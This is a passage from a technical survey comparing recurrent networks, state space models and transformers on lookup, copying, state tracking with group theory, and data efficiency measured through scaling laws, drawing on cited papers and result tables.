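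3. The output function has a limited slope, so lists that are far apart require states that are far apart.
4. The states, after multiplication by the matrix U that connects them to the output function, lie in a ball whose radius is proportional to the norm of U. A ball has room for exponentially many well-separated points only if its dimension and its radius are large enough.

Let Λ be the slope of the output function, measured with states scaled to length at most 1. To achieve a small error, an RNN needs a width of at least order N/log(1 + Λ²‖U‖²) and a ‖U‖² of at least order N/(Λ² log(1 + width)). Widening the network does little to reduce the ‖U‖ it needs, because the width appears only inside a logarithm.

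### Small weights and memorised examples

Because the RNN needs large weights, there is a lower bound on the amount of data needed for learning when training favours small weights. The theorem applies to a learner that selects, among all RNNs of a given shape with nearly minimal training error, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The training set consists of n sequences, each with the correct output at one randomly chosen position.

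An RNN can fit these n outputs without looking anything up. It can ignore its state and project the current token onto a line, as the network of Zhang and colleagues does to fit random labels. For a suitable line, the projected tokens are at least of order 1/n² apart, so there is a limit to how steep the fitted function has to be. With constant probability over the training set, the sum of squared weights is then at most of order n³, whatever the sequence length.

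Looking up the right token requires larger weights when N is large. If the output function has L layers, the product of the layers' norms must be at least of order √N, up to logarithms. The sum of squared weights is smallest when the layers have equal norms, and even then it is at least of order (N/log(width))^(1/L). As long as the number of examples n is small enough that n³ is well below this amount, the learner selects a network that memorises the examples, and its error on new sequences stays above a fixed constant. The number of examples needed therefore grows at least like a power of N.

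### What the lower bound covers

The power may be small. With L = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, n³ exceeds √N when n exceeds N^(1/6). For sequences of a million tokens, the bound rules out learning from fewer than about ten examples, and it rises to only about 100 examples at a trillion tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues don't specify the exponent or the other constants. They also require the width to be at most e^(N^c) for some c < 1, limit the depth of the output function, and limit the weights by a similar exponential. These conditions are mild for long sequences.

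The assumption that the learner sees only one correct output per sequence matters more. If it saw all N outputs, memorising them by the same construction could require up to (nN)³ instead of n³. This is far more than the proved minimum for lookup, so the proof would no longer work.

The bound also depends on the preference for small weights. When d = 10 and there is no noise, ten examples give ten linear equations in the ten unknown coordinates of u, which is enough to determine u. An RNN can therefore learn the task from ten examples at any sequence length if its recurrent part is fixed to store every token in its own slot, its output part is fixed to retrieve the listed token, and only u is trained. The state of this network needs Nd coordinates. The theorem shows that one natural way of training RNNs needs more data as sequences get longer, but other ways may not.

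Their experiments use q = 1, d = 10, a linear g and Gaussian inputs, with results averaged over five runs. They trained each network with AdamW, a gradient method that also shrinks the weights at every step, and counted the examples needed to reach a fixed test error. On the general task, both feedforward and recurrent networks needed many more examples as N grew. On the simple task, the number of examples the recurrent networks needed was closer to that of the transformers, and it depended much less on N than it did for the feedforward networks. For N = 100, the attention weights of a trained transformer matched the construction in the proof.

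The target error was 0.7 on the general task and 0.02 on the simple one. Since always outputting 0 gives an error of 1, the general experiment measures how soon a network starts to learn, not how soon it learns the task well. The networks trained online, on fresh examples instead of a fixed set, and had little opportunity to memorise. The RNNs therefore probably learned slowly for a different reason from the one in the theorem, such as the difficulty of finding good weights by gradient descent.

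### Copying with enough memory

Copying experiments show more clearly the difference between having enough memory and learning to use it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave models a random string and a marker, then had them repeat the string. A recurrent model produces its whole answer from its state at the marker, so it can give at most as many different answers as it has possible states. If it has S possible states and the strings have L tokens from an alphabet of size D, it makes a mistake on a random string with probability at least 1 − S/D^L.

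A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits. The best Mamba model in Jelassi and colleagues' experiments had 24 layers of width 1,024 and 32 state coordinates per channel, or more than 780,000 numbers in total. The theorem therefore does not prevent it from copying such strings. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model with enough room for the text may still not learn to store it.

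They trained a transformer and a Mamba model with about 160 million weights each, and an LSTM, an older recurrent network with gates, with about 40 million. The results were:

| Longest training string | Mamba, compared with transformers | LSTM, compared with transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 letters | 10 times as many examples | 100 times as many examples |
| 300 letters | 100 times as many examples | did not learn the task |

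Increasing the sequence length tenfold made Mamba's disadvantage ten times larger, even though its state had far more capacity than the task required at both lengths.

A transformer can copy by finding where the last n letters it wrote occur in the input and outputting the letter that follows them. This fails only if the input contains the same run of n letters twice. The probability of that is below L²/D^n, which is less than 0.8% for 300 letters and n = 5. The trained transformers seem to have used this method with n of about 5, since their accuracy began to fall when Jelassi and colleagues planted a repeated run of five or more letters in the input.

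They also varied the order of the query and the text. In one task, the model read a text and then a query, a short run of letters from the text, and had to output the letters that followed that run. After training on texts of at most 30 letters, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer ones. When the query came first, both models generalised perfectly to longer texts, since they could store the run and wait for it to appear. This matches the difference between the general and simple versions of sparse token regression.

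The gap also appears in pretrained language models. When the prompt contained a phone book with at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights retrieved numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

### Reasoning steps and an extra attention layer

Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, does not remove the limit on memory. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) prove in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that if an RNN's state grows more slowly than the input length, then for long enough inputs the RNN cannot look up a token by its position, or find the token that followed a given one, with a chain of thought of any length. The RNN writes these steps after reading the input and computes them only from its state, so they cannot recover information that the state has lost.

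Some tasks require lookup even when this isn't obvious. One example is deciding whether a graph is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. Wen and colleagues start with a string of bits and two hub nodes. They add a node for each bit, connected to the first hub if the bit is 0 and to the second if it is 1, and then add an edge between nodes k and k + 1. If bits k and k + 1 differ, this edge joins the two hubs' groups into a tree. If they are equal, it closes a loop. The edge list can give the edges that encode the bits first and the edge between nodes k and k + 1 last, so a network that answers correctly for every k must remember which neighbouring bits differ.

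In their experiments on such graphs, neither Mamba nor transformers learned the task without a chain of thought. With one, Mamba's accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, and transformers consistently did better. Wen and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their theorem, but a graph of 64 nodes encodes only 62 bits, which fit in two 32-bit numbers. At this size, the difficulty is more likely due to training than to the size of the state.

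Adding a single transformer layer after the RNN removes the theoretical limit. The combined network can do the lookup tasks directly, and with a chain of thought it can simulate any polynomial-time Turing machine. In the tree experiments, Mamba with one such layer performed about as well as the transformers. Whether a search tool also helps depends on the kind of search it supports. If every second token is the same filler symbol, a tool that returns the token after a given one returns only filler, and an RNN with a small state still cannot look up a token by position. It can do so with a tool that searches by regular expression, a language for describing text patterns. These theorems concern what the networks can represent, and Wen and colleagues do not analyse training or generalisation.

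### Input gates and state gates

Some lookup tasks need very little memory. In the induction-head task, a known trigger token appears twice, and the network must output the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. The state has to hold only that token, but the network has to recognise which token to store.

Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, study this with the update

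h_t = (1 − aδ_t) h_{t−1} + δ_t x_t,

where the gate δ_t lies between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 keeps the old state, and when a = 1, a gate near 1 replaces it with the current input. An input gate is a sigmoid of w x_t + b, as in a simplified Mamba, and a state gate is a sigmoid of w h_{t−1} + b. The constant b is the gate's bias. A dual gate uses both the input and the state.

An input gate treats a token the same way wherever it occurs, so it cannot open in response to the previous token being the trigger, but a state gate can. Suppose a = 1, w = 1 and b = 0, the state starts at −10, the trigger is encoded as e^15 (about 3.3 million), and the other tokens are encoded as −22, −23 and so on. At first the gate is about 0.00005, so ordinary tokens barely change the state, but the trigger is large enough to raise it to about 138. The gate is then fully open, and the next token, say −22, replaces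 the state. This closes the gate to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even the second trigger changes the state by less than 0.001, and the network can output the stored token.

With suitable encodings, a single state coordinate with a state gate can solve the task for any vocabulary and any sequence length. Zattra and colleagues prove that a single coordinate with an input gate cannot, even for three tokens and sequences of length five, if its multiplier stays between −1 and 1. In their proof, a weighted average of the final states for one answer always equals a weighted average of the final states for the other, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

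The theorems cover only a single coordinate, so they also trained models with 64 input features and eight state coordinates for each. They used induction-head sequences of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024, and a selective-copying task, in which the model must reproduce five tokens scattered among 100 blanks. The average accuracy over three runs was:

| Gate | Induction heads, no bias | Induction heads, with bias | Copying, no bias | Copying, with bias |
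|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 26.7% | 76.5% |
| State | 83.6% | 32.7% | 9.0% | 27.5% |
| Dual | 99.6% | 99.5% | 88.1% | 97.2% |

Input gates did better than state gates on selective copying, where the token itself shows whether it is worth storing, so the advantage the theorems prove for state gates does not extend to every task.

A state gate with a bias can represent everything that one without a bias can, since b can be 0, but adding the bias reduced accuracy on induction heads from 83.6% to 32.7%, with large differences between runs. Zattra and colleagues then took state-gated models trained without a bias, added a bias of 0, and continued training. These models reached 99.4%, compared with 97.2% for models that received the same extra training without a bias. Good weights therefore exist for models with a bias, but training from a random start often failed to find them.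 On selective copying, adding the bias roughly tripled the accuracy of both the input gate and the state gate.

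## Tracking a state with diagonal state space models

In the general lookup task, a recurrent network needs a state large enough to hold the whole sequence. State tracking means computing the current state of a system from a sequence of updates. It can take only a few bits of memory, but those bits can change at every step. For parity, the state is one bit, and each 1 in the input flips it. In a shell game with three cups, the state is the order of the cups, and each move rearranges them. In a program, the state is the values of the variables. If x, y and z start as 0, 1 and 2, and the program swaps x with y, then y with z, then x with y again, you have to follow all three swaps to find that x is now 2.

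RNNs with a nonlinear update can track any system with finitely many states. Theorists have used group theory to work out how the systems an SSM can track depend on its transition matrix.

### Groups of moves

A group is a collection of moves with three properties. Doing any two moves in a row has the same effect as a single move in the collection, one move changes nothing, and every move can be undone by a move in the collection. Flipping a bit and leaving it alone form a group of two moves, C2. Adding a number from 0 to n − 1 modulo n gives a group of n moves, Cn. The six ways to rearrange three cups form the group S3, and the 120 ways to rearrange five form S5, which is unrelated to the SSM also called S5.

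A group is Abelian if the order of the moves never matters. Addition modulo n is Abelian, but S3 is not. If the cups start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then rotating all three one place to the right gives CBA, while rotating first and then swapping gives ACB.

A solvable group can be reduced, in a series of Abelian steps, to the single move that changes nothing. Each step uses a summary of the moves that does not depend on their order. The moves whose summary records no change form a smaller group, which the next step reduces in the same way. For S3, the first summary is whether a move takes an odd or an even number of swaps. The even moves are the two rotations and doing nothing. They form an Abelian group, so S3 can be reduced in two steps. For S5, the first step leaves the 60 even rearrangements, which form the group A5. The only order-independent summary of A5 treats all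 its moves alike, so the reduction stops there, and neither S5 nor A5 is solvable.

### From circuits to negative multipliers

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that SSMs with a fixed transition matrix, and SSMs with a real diagonal matrix that depends on the input, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of AND, OR and threshold gates, where a threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1. Researchers widely believe that such circuits cannot track non-solvable groups such as S5. If so, these SSMs cannot either.

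*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) points out that this argument rests on an unproved conjecture and does not show which problems inside TC⁰ an SSM can solve. Parity is inside TC⁰, because threshold gates can count the 1s, but Mamba cannot compute it for inputs of every length.

Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved this for every diagonal SSM with no negative multipliers, assuming a fixed number of binary digits after the point. When the input is a long run of 1s, the state settles instead of alternating, as in the floating-point result of Nowak and colleagues. If a coordinate grows without limit, the layer rescales it before using it, and the rescaled value also settles.

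A single number can track parity. It starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 for every 1 in the input and leaves it unchanged for every 0, so its sign gives the parity. This requires a multiplier that depends on the input and can be negative, and every SSM that Sarrof and colleagues surveyed lacked at least one of these two features.

Non-negative multipliers are enough for other kinds of tracking. Sarrof and colleagues show that two layers can always recall the bit that followed the most recent "write" instruction. The first layer records the latest instruction, and the second overwrites its state if that instruction was "write" and keeps it otherwise. More generally, SSMs with non-negative multipliers can model exactly the regular languages that require no counting modulo a number.

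*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2025) extended the analysis to non-diagonal transition matrices. Parity requires an eigenvalue outside the non-negative real numbers. Counting modulo 3, or any other number that is not a power of two, requires products of transition matrices with non-real eigenvalues. A non-real multiplier provides such an eigenvalue directly, and a non-real cube root of 1 is enough for counting modulo 3.

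They also modified two existing models. In Negative Mamba, they replaced each Mamba multiplier a with 2a − 1, which extends its range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear RNN with the transition matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector that depends on the input. Allowing β to reach 2 turns this matrix into a reflection, which swaps two coordinates when k = (1, −1)/√2.

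### One Abelian step per layer

Shakerinava and colleagues consider diagonal SSMs whose multipliers can be complex and depend on the input. They prove that such a model with k layers can track a group at finite precision, for sequences of any length, if and only if the group can be reduced to the trivial group in at most k steps, where each step passes to a normal subgroup with an Abelian quotient. A single layer can therefore track only Abelian groups. S3 needs two layers, and no number of layers can track S5. The theorem does not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

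For one layer, the proof considers a single coordinate, which each move updates as h → λh + b. If |λ| < 1 for some move, repeating that move enough times returns the cups to their original order but erases the coordinate's earlier value, so the coordinate cannot hold lasting information about the order. If |λ| > 1, the coordinate overflows. The only remaining case is |λ| = 1, where the move rotates the coordinate around some centre in the complex plane.

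If all moves rotate around the same centre, their order does not matter, so the group must be Abelian. If two moves have different centres, some combination of them shifts the state, and repeating that combination makes the state grow forever. For example, let h → −h stand for swapping the first two cups and h → 2 − h for swapping the last two. Doing the first swap and then the second adds 2 to the state. Doing this pair three times restores the order of the cups but adds 6 to the state.

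With unlimited precision, this growing number would be enough to track S3. Starting from h = 0.5, the remainder of h after division by 6 takes six different values, one for each order of the cups. In 32-bit arithmetic, the method works for several million moves, until the number becomes too large for its last digit to be stored. The theorem excludes one-layer tracking of S3 over unlimited length, a much stronger requirement than tracking it for 1,000 steps. However, a trained decoder would have to learn to compute the remainder.

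### Three cups in two layers

Two layers can track S3 without using a number that keeps growing. Shakerinava and colleagues describe every move as an optional swap of the first two cups followed by a rotation to the right by 0, 1 or 2 places. For example, swapping the last two cups is the same as swapping the first two and then rotating by two places.

The first layer stores 1 or −1 and changes sign whenever the move includes a swap. The second layer stores an angle. It adds 120 degrees for each place of rotation if the first layer now holds 1, and subtracts 120 degrees if it holds −1. The three swaps from the program above, followed by a rotation, give:

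| Move | Includes a swap | Places rotated | First layer | Second layer | Order of the cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | 0° | ABC |
| Swap the first two | yes | 0 | −1 | 0° | BAC |
| Swap the last two | yes | 2 | 1 | 240° | BCA |
| Swap the first two | yes | 0 | −1 | 240° | CBA |
| Rotate right by one | no | 1 | −1 | 120° | ACB |

We read off the order by starting with ABC. If the first layer holds 1, we rotate the cups right one place for every 120 degrees. If it holds −1, we swap the first two cups, then rotate left by the same rule. In the last row, the swap gives BAC and one rotation to the left gives ACB.

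Each layer only multiplies its state by a number of absolute value 1, and within a layer these multiplications commute. The order of the moves still matters because the first layer's state determines which way the second layer's state turns. Rotating and then swapping leaves the second layer's state at 120 degrees, while swapping and then rotating leaves it at 240.

### Solutions that training does not find

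Shakerinava and colleagues then trained models with one and two layers on nine groups, using sequences that grew from length 2 to at most 60. They tested on lengths up to 1,000 and recorded the longest length of at least 100 at which accuracy was above 90%. For each model they searched over three state sizes, three learning rates and three learning-rate schedules, and reported the best of three random seeds.

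The complex models were AUSSM, an SSM whose multipliers all have size 1, and a simplified version of it. Mamba failed on every group. The table gives some of the results for the other two-layer models:

| Group | Negative Mamba | Simplified AUSSM | AUSSM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (parity) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| C60 | fails | 260 | fails | fails |
| C2 × C4 | 360 | 160 | fails | 1,000 |
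| S3 | fails | fails | fails | 1,000 |
| A4 | fails | fails | fails | 1,000 |
| A5 | fails | fails | fails | fails |

A4 consists of the 12 even rearrangements of four objects and, like S3, can be broken down into two Abelian groups. The two complex models can therefore represent both A4 and S3, but neither learned to track either group on sequences longer than those in training. Depth did help Negative Mamba on C2 × C4, which two layers with real multipliers can track but one cannot.

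According to the paper's text, the two-layer RNN struggled on A4, but the table shows otherwise. The table is probably right, because a two-layer tanh RNN reached 1,000 on A4 in a similar experiment in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026). The first paper's RNN did fail on C60 at both depths, while a one-layer simplified AUSSM reached 300. It also failed on A5, so RNNs, too, can fail to learn a task they can represent.

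When Shakerinava and colleagues started AUSSM close to the known solution for S3, training succeeded, and the model worked on sequences at least four times longer than those it had trained on. Training from an ordinary random start therefore failed because it either did not reach the good weights or settled on others that fit short sequences, not because of approximation error.

The experiment does not measure how error falls with more examples, and the paper does not give the number of training sequences. Chung and colleagues, who used the same search grid, generated 10,000 sequences at each stage as the length doubled from 2 to 60, for a total of up to 60,000. With this amount of data, AUSSM did not complete the training lengths on S3 at either depth, so it failed before it had to extrapolate. The simplified AUSSM completed them, and with two layers it reached length 100.

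### Errors that do not shrink

Chung and colleagues attribute much of the difference between SSMs and RNNs to what happens to small errors. The update of an SSM is affine, meaning it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, neither of which depends on the state. When a sequence of moves changes nothing overall, such as swapping the same two cups twice, an exact tracker must return each of its six reference states, one for each order of the cups, to itself. An affine map that fixes all six also preserves the differences between them, so if the state has drifted part of the way from one reference state towards another, the moves leave that drift unchanged.

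A nonlinear update can remove the drift. The parity tracker above alternates between 1 and −1, so an error of 0.01 persists. If the multipliers are 2 and −2 and the result passes through tanh, the state alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96, and each step shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size.

An affine tracker can still work for a long time if its errors are small. This is the case L = 1 of the earlier bound on error growth, where a constant error per step adds up in proportion to the number of steps. On C60, neighbouring states are 6 degrees apart, so the tracker gives the right answer as long as its total error stays below 3 degrees. A consistent error just under 0.05 degrees per step produces no wrong answers up to length 60, but reaching length 1,000 requires an error below 0.003 degrees per step. Correct answers on the training lengths are therefore weak evidence that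 the weights are accurate enough for longer sequences.

In the experiments, a tanh RNN and an RNN whose gate depends on its state reached 1,000 on C2, C6 and S3 at both depths with every seed. The affine models varied widely. On S3, Negative Mamba reached 100 with one layer and 200 with two. With two layers, an RNN whose gate depends only on the input, and which is therefore affine, reached 1,000 at best but averaged 467 over three seeds.

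They also added noise to the state at step 20 of S3 sequences. By step 1,000, the tanh RNN had reduced the resulting error by a factor of about 200,000. Negative Mamba roughly halved the error by step 100, but through a general decay that also shrinks the differences between the six reference states.

To predict when a model would fail, they measured the spread of states that represent the same order of the cups, divided by the smallest distance between the average states for different orders. When this ratio exceeds 1/2, a typical state may lie closer to the wrong average than to its own. Across 107 runs on S3, the time at which the ratio passed 1/2 correlated at 0.87 with the longest length the model could handle, on logarithmic scales. This is good evidence that accumulated error limits affine trackers once they have learned the task, but it does not explain why AUSSM failed to learn S3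 on short sequences.

Nonlinear updates are harder to parallelize. Two affine updates in a row are equivalent to one affine update, so a parallel computer can combine them in pairs and compute all the states of a sequence in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with its length. An ordinary RNN's updates are nonlinear, so it has to compute its states one after another.

### How many sequences tracking takes

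In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest training set from which a model learns state tracking, which the studies above did not measure. For each task, they searched for the smallest number of training sequences with which at least one of 15 runs reached a validation loss below 10⁻⁴. The study took more than 200,000 training runs. The test sequences had the same lengths as the training sequences.

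They compared a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer dense SSM, whose update multiplies the state by a full matrix that depends on the input. For parity on sequences of 2 to 20 bits, the numbers of training sequences were:

| Model | Final answer only | Running parity written after the sequence | Running parity beside each bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not learned | 744 | about 2,000 |
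| LSTM | 64 | about 13,400 | 2 |
| Dense SSM | 38 | not learned | 2 |

When the running parity appears beside each bit, two training sequences can be enough to learn parity because they contain many examples of the same one-step rule. Writing the running parity after the sequence is much harder for the recurrent models because, like copying, it requires recalling the whole input. A transformer can also use its own earlier answers.

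The number of training sequences needed grew with the size of the group. When the training set contained the shortest sequences first, up to length 10, the dense SSM with labels beside each input needed 26 sequences for addition modulo 5, 225 for modulo 15, 2,500 for modulo 50 and 10,000 for modulo 100. An addition table modulo m has m² entries, almost exactly the number of sequences needed in each case. The model seems to have learned the table entry by entry instead of inferring the pattern from part of it.

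Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the number of sequences needed to learn all lengths together with the total needed to learn each length separately. For addition modulo 5, recurrent models needed far fewer sequences when they learned all lengths together, except when they had to write the running totals after the sequence. The transformer needed about as many sequences or fewer when it learned each length separately. When it wrote the running totals after the sequence, the separate models together needed only 0.28 times as many sequences as the joint model. On the other two formats, learning the lengths together helped Mamba somewhat more than it helped the transformer, but much less than it helped the LSTM and the dense SSM. The pattern was the same for permutations of five objects.

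The study did not include a diagonal SSM with complex multipliers, so it is still unknown whether the two-layer models that fail on S3 would learn it from more data.

### Tracking variables in code

Most state-tracking experiments supply the correct state at every step, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token of ordinary text. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turned permutations of five objects into Python sessions. Each command rearranges five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. The model has to follow the rearrangements to predict the printed output.

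They trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet from scratch, each with just under 300 million weights. One version of DeltaNet had eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and the other between −1 and 1. Training had four stages, starting with 8 commands and a print after each one, and ending with 64 commands and a print after every eighth. The main text gives 15,000 sessions as the total, while the appendix gives 15,000 for each stage.

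Only the version with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables, which it did with all five random seeds, and it also worked on longer sessions with fewer prints. DeltaNet can track S5, which is not solvable, because its transition matrices are not diagonal and different reflections need not commute. In a separate test, a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion weights quickly lost accuracy as the prints became less frequent, even when each command swapped only two variables.

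In the trained DeltaNet, a single attention-like head in the twelfth layer tracked the state. It set β close to 2 at most steps, which makes its transition matrix nearly a reflection. Restricting that head's eigenvalues to between 0 and 1 made the model much less accurate, while restricting any other head in the layer made no difference.

Tracking state is harder in real programs because some updates are hidden. Suppose a program swaps b and c with probability 1/2, then prints b, which has not changed. A reader can conclude that c has not changed either. A linear recurrence that stores a probability for each variable and position can set the entry for b back to 1, but the entry for c stays at 1/2 and falls to 1/4 after the next such swap and print. The output layer can correct for this by rescaling the entries until they become too small to store. In 32-bit arithmetic, an entry reaches zero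 after about 150 halvings. Siems and colleagues show this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities. Their result is strong evidence of a difficulty, but it does not prove that every linear recurrence would fail.

### Selecting a transition matrix by lookup

A model can also store many transition matrices and select one at each step. In *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026), every layer above the first has a bank of 2^D matrices, and a tree of D comparisons uses the current token and the state of the layer below to select one. Since the choice does not depend on the layer's own state, the update remains affine in that state and the model can still train in parallel. Each matrix combines rotations with multipliers between −1 and 1.

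These matrices can track S5 exactly if five coordinates store the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and each move permutes them. The stored values are then always small whole numbers, so 8-bit integer arithmetic makes no rounding errors at any sequence length. The theorem of Chung and colleagues still applies, because the model could not correct an error if one occurred, but no errors occur in this construction.

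Santoni trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens for 100,000 steps and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256, choosing the best of three seeds by validation score. On S5, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.8%, the results were:

| Model | Trains in parallel | Accuracy on S5 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 99.5% |
| Yggdrasil | yes | 100.0% |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections per step | yes | 93.5% |
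| DeltaProduct, two reflections per step | yes | 68.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 1.8% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 1.0% |
| Transformer | yes | 1.0% |

DeltaProduct extends DeltaNet by multiplying several reflections at each step. Yggdrasil was the only parallel model to exceed 90% accuracy on all five tasks in the study, which included parity and A5. Removing its rotations left diagonal matrices and reduced its accuracy on S5 and A5 to chance. This agrees with Santoni's proof that no stack of diagonal affine layers can track A5 if each layer has finitely many reachable states.

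Gated DeltaNet's results depended heavily on the task. It reached 99.9% on A5, which is non-solvable like S5 and contains half of S5's permutations. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment does not show whether the weaker ones would have learned S5 with longer training.

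## Measured data efficiency in language modelling

No theorem gives the number of tokens an architecture needs to predict text well, because nobody has a mathematical description of the distribution that text comes from. Researchers therefore train different architectures on the same text and measure how well each one predicts it.

The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always split its probability evenly among ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

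### Four kinds of comparison

Published comparisons hold different things equal:

- With equal tokens, every model trains on the same amount of text.
- With equal parameters, every model has the same number of trained weights.
- With equal compute, every training run takes the same number of arithmetic operations.
- With equal inference cost, every model takes about the same time or memory to generate text.

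Recurrence takes less compute per token than attention when sequences are long. At equal compute, a recurrent model can therefore be larger than a transformer, and may predict better simply because of its size. Comparing models at equal inference compute and memory favours the recurrent model in the same way, because a transformer has to store and reread vectors for all earlier tokens. Measuring how much a model learns from each token requires a comparison at equal numbers of training tokens that accounts for any difference in size. Equal parameter counts are not enough if one model was trained on more text.

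One way to account for size is to fit a scaling law, in the form that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The term with N behaves roughly like approximation error and the term with D like estimation error, although both also contain optimisation error. Data efficiency depends on B and β. In recent fits, β is near 0.22, so lowering B by 10% gives the same data term with 38% fewer tokens.

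### Equal compute

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTM models on the same web text. The main layer of xLSTM is a selective SSM because it updates a matrix-shaped state linearly, with gates that depend on the input. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM models had lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget.

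They then searched for the best model size at each budget. The best xLSTM models were larger than the best transformers, but both trained on similar numbers of tokens. The losses of both architectures fell close to a single line when plotted against model size. The xLSTM models were probably larger because xLSTM uses less compute to mix information across positions, which leaves more for extra layers or width.

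The study doesn't show whether xLSTM also learns more per token. If both findings held exactly, an xLSTM model would match a transformer of the same size with a smaller compute budget, and therefore fewer tokens. But both are approximate readings of fitted curves, so this is weak evidence. The compute advantage also depends on sequence length. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens made the best transformer considerably smaller but changed the best xLSTM only slightly.

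*Every Attention Matters* (2025) also compares models at equal compute. Its hybrids, which use several linear attention layers for each ordinary attention layer, had a lower training loss than a pure transformer.

### Equal tokens and equal size

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with the same procedure. They compared a transformer with Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which adds to DeltaNet a decay that can fade the whole state at once. The perplexities on held-out text, and the average accuracy on seven benchmark tests, were:

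| Model | 180M | 440M | 880M | 1.5B | Accuracy at 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.89 | 13.03 | 11.42 | 10.51 | 55.4% |
| GDN | 16.52 | 13.01 | 11.37 | 10.45 | 55.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 16.76 | 13.00 | 11.35 | 10.47 | 55.7% |
| Mamba-3 | 16.59 | 12.87 | 11.23 | 10.35 | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 16.46 | 12.72 | 11.11 | 10.24 | 57.6% |

Above 180 million parameters, the first three models are nearly tied. Mamba-3 is consistently a little better, and its multi-input version, which writes four inputs into the state at each step, is better still. Lahoti and colleagues narrowed the multi-input version's feedforward layers to keep its parameter count the same. This version generates text about as fast as Mamba-2 but takes up to twice as long to train. It therefore performs better at equal tokens, parameters and generation speed, but the table doesn't show whether it would at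 equal training compute.

Mamba-3 has complex multipliers, which let it track parity where Mamba-2 fails, but they may not be why it predicts text better. In a separate test at 440 million parameters, removing two other changes, a new rule for combining neighbouring inputs and some added constants, raised perplexity from 15.72 to 16.68. The transformer still retrieved information from its context much more reliably than any of the pure recurrent models.

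### A hybrid that needs fewer tokens

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, fitted scaling laws to a transformer, a pure GDN, and a hybrid with three GDN layers for every attention layer, all trained on identical data. They trained each architecture at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss at five points between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter.

Fitting all five constants separately for each architecture left too much uncertainty for a comparison. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). A was similar, at 70.1 and 71.8. If nothing else differed, the hybrid would need about 43% fewer tokens. This reduction ranges from 8%, using the nearest ends of the two intervals for B, to 66%, using the farthest ends. The intervals may be too narrow, because the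 35 measurements for each architecture come from only seven training runs.

Merrill and colleagues matched the models' depth and width but not their parameter counts, so the hybrid labelled 760 million has 948 million parameters. Under the transformer's fitted law, increasing the parameter count from 760 to 948 million reduces the loss by about 0.04. The hybrid's lower B reduces the loss by about the same amount at 120 billion tokens, so a comparison that ignored size would roughly double the hybrid's apparent advantage. Merrill and colleagues avoid this by using the exact counts in the fit.

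The transformer's curve can also be used to convert the differences in the Mamba-3 table into rough amounts of training text. At 100 billion tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer would need about 8% more text to match GDN, 22% more to match Mamba-3 and 40% more to match its multi-input version. This conversion is crude because the curve comes from different text.

At equal model size, the fitted laws project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, a size far beyond those in the study. The evidence for the hybrid's advantage is weaker at equal compute. For a budget of 10²² operations, the projected losses are 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval for the difference includes zero.

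A larger run also supports the claim of better data efficiency. A hybrid with 7.0 billion parameters matched the web-text loss of Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion, after 35% fewer training tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after 49% fewer. The training set-ups were nearly the same. However, GDN replaced only the three quarters of Olmo 3's layers that attend to a window of recent tokens. At the end of pretraining the hybrid scored higher on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6), so a lower loss did not mean a better score on every task.

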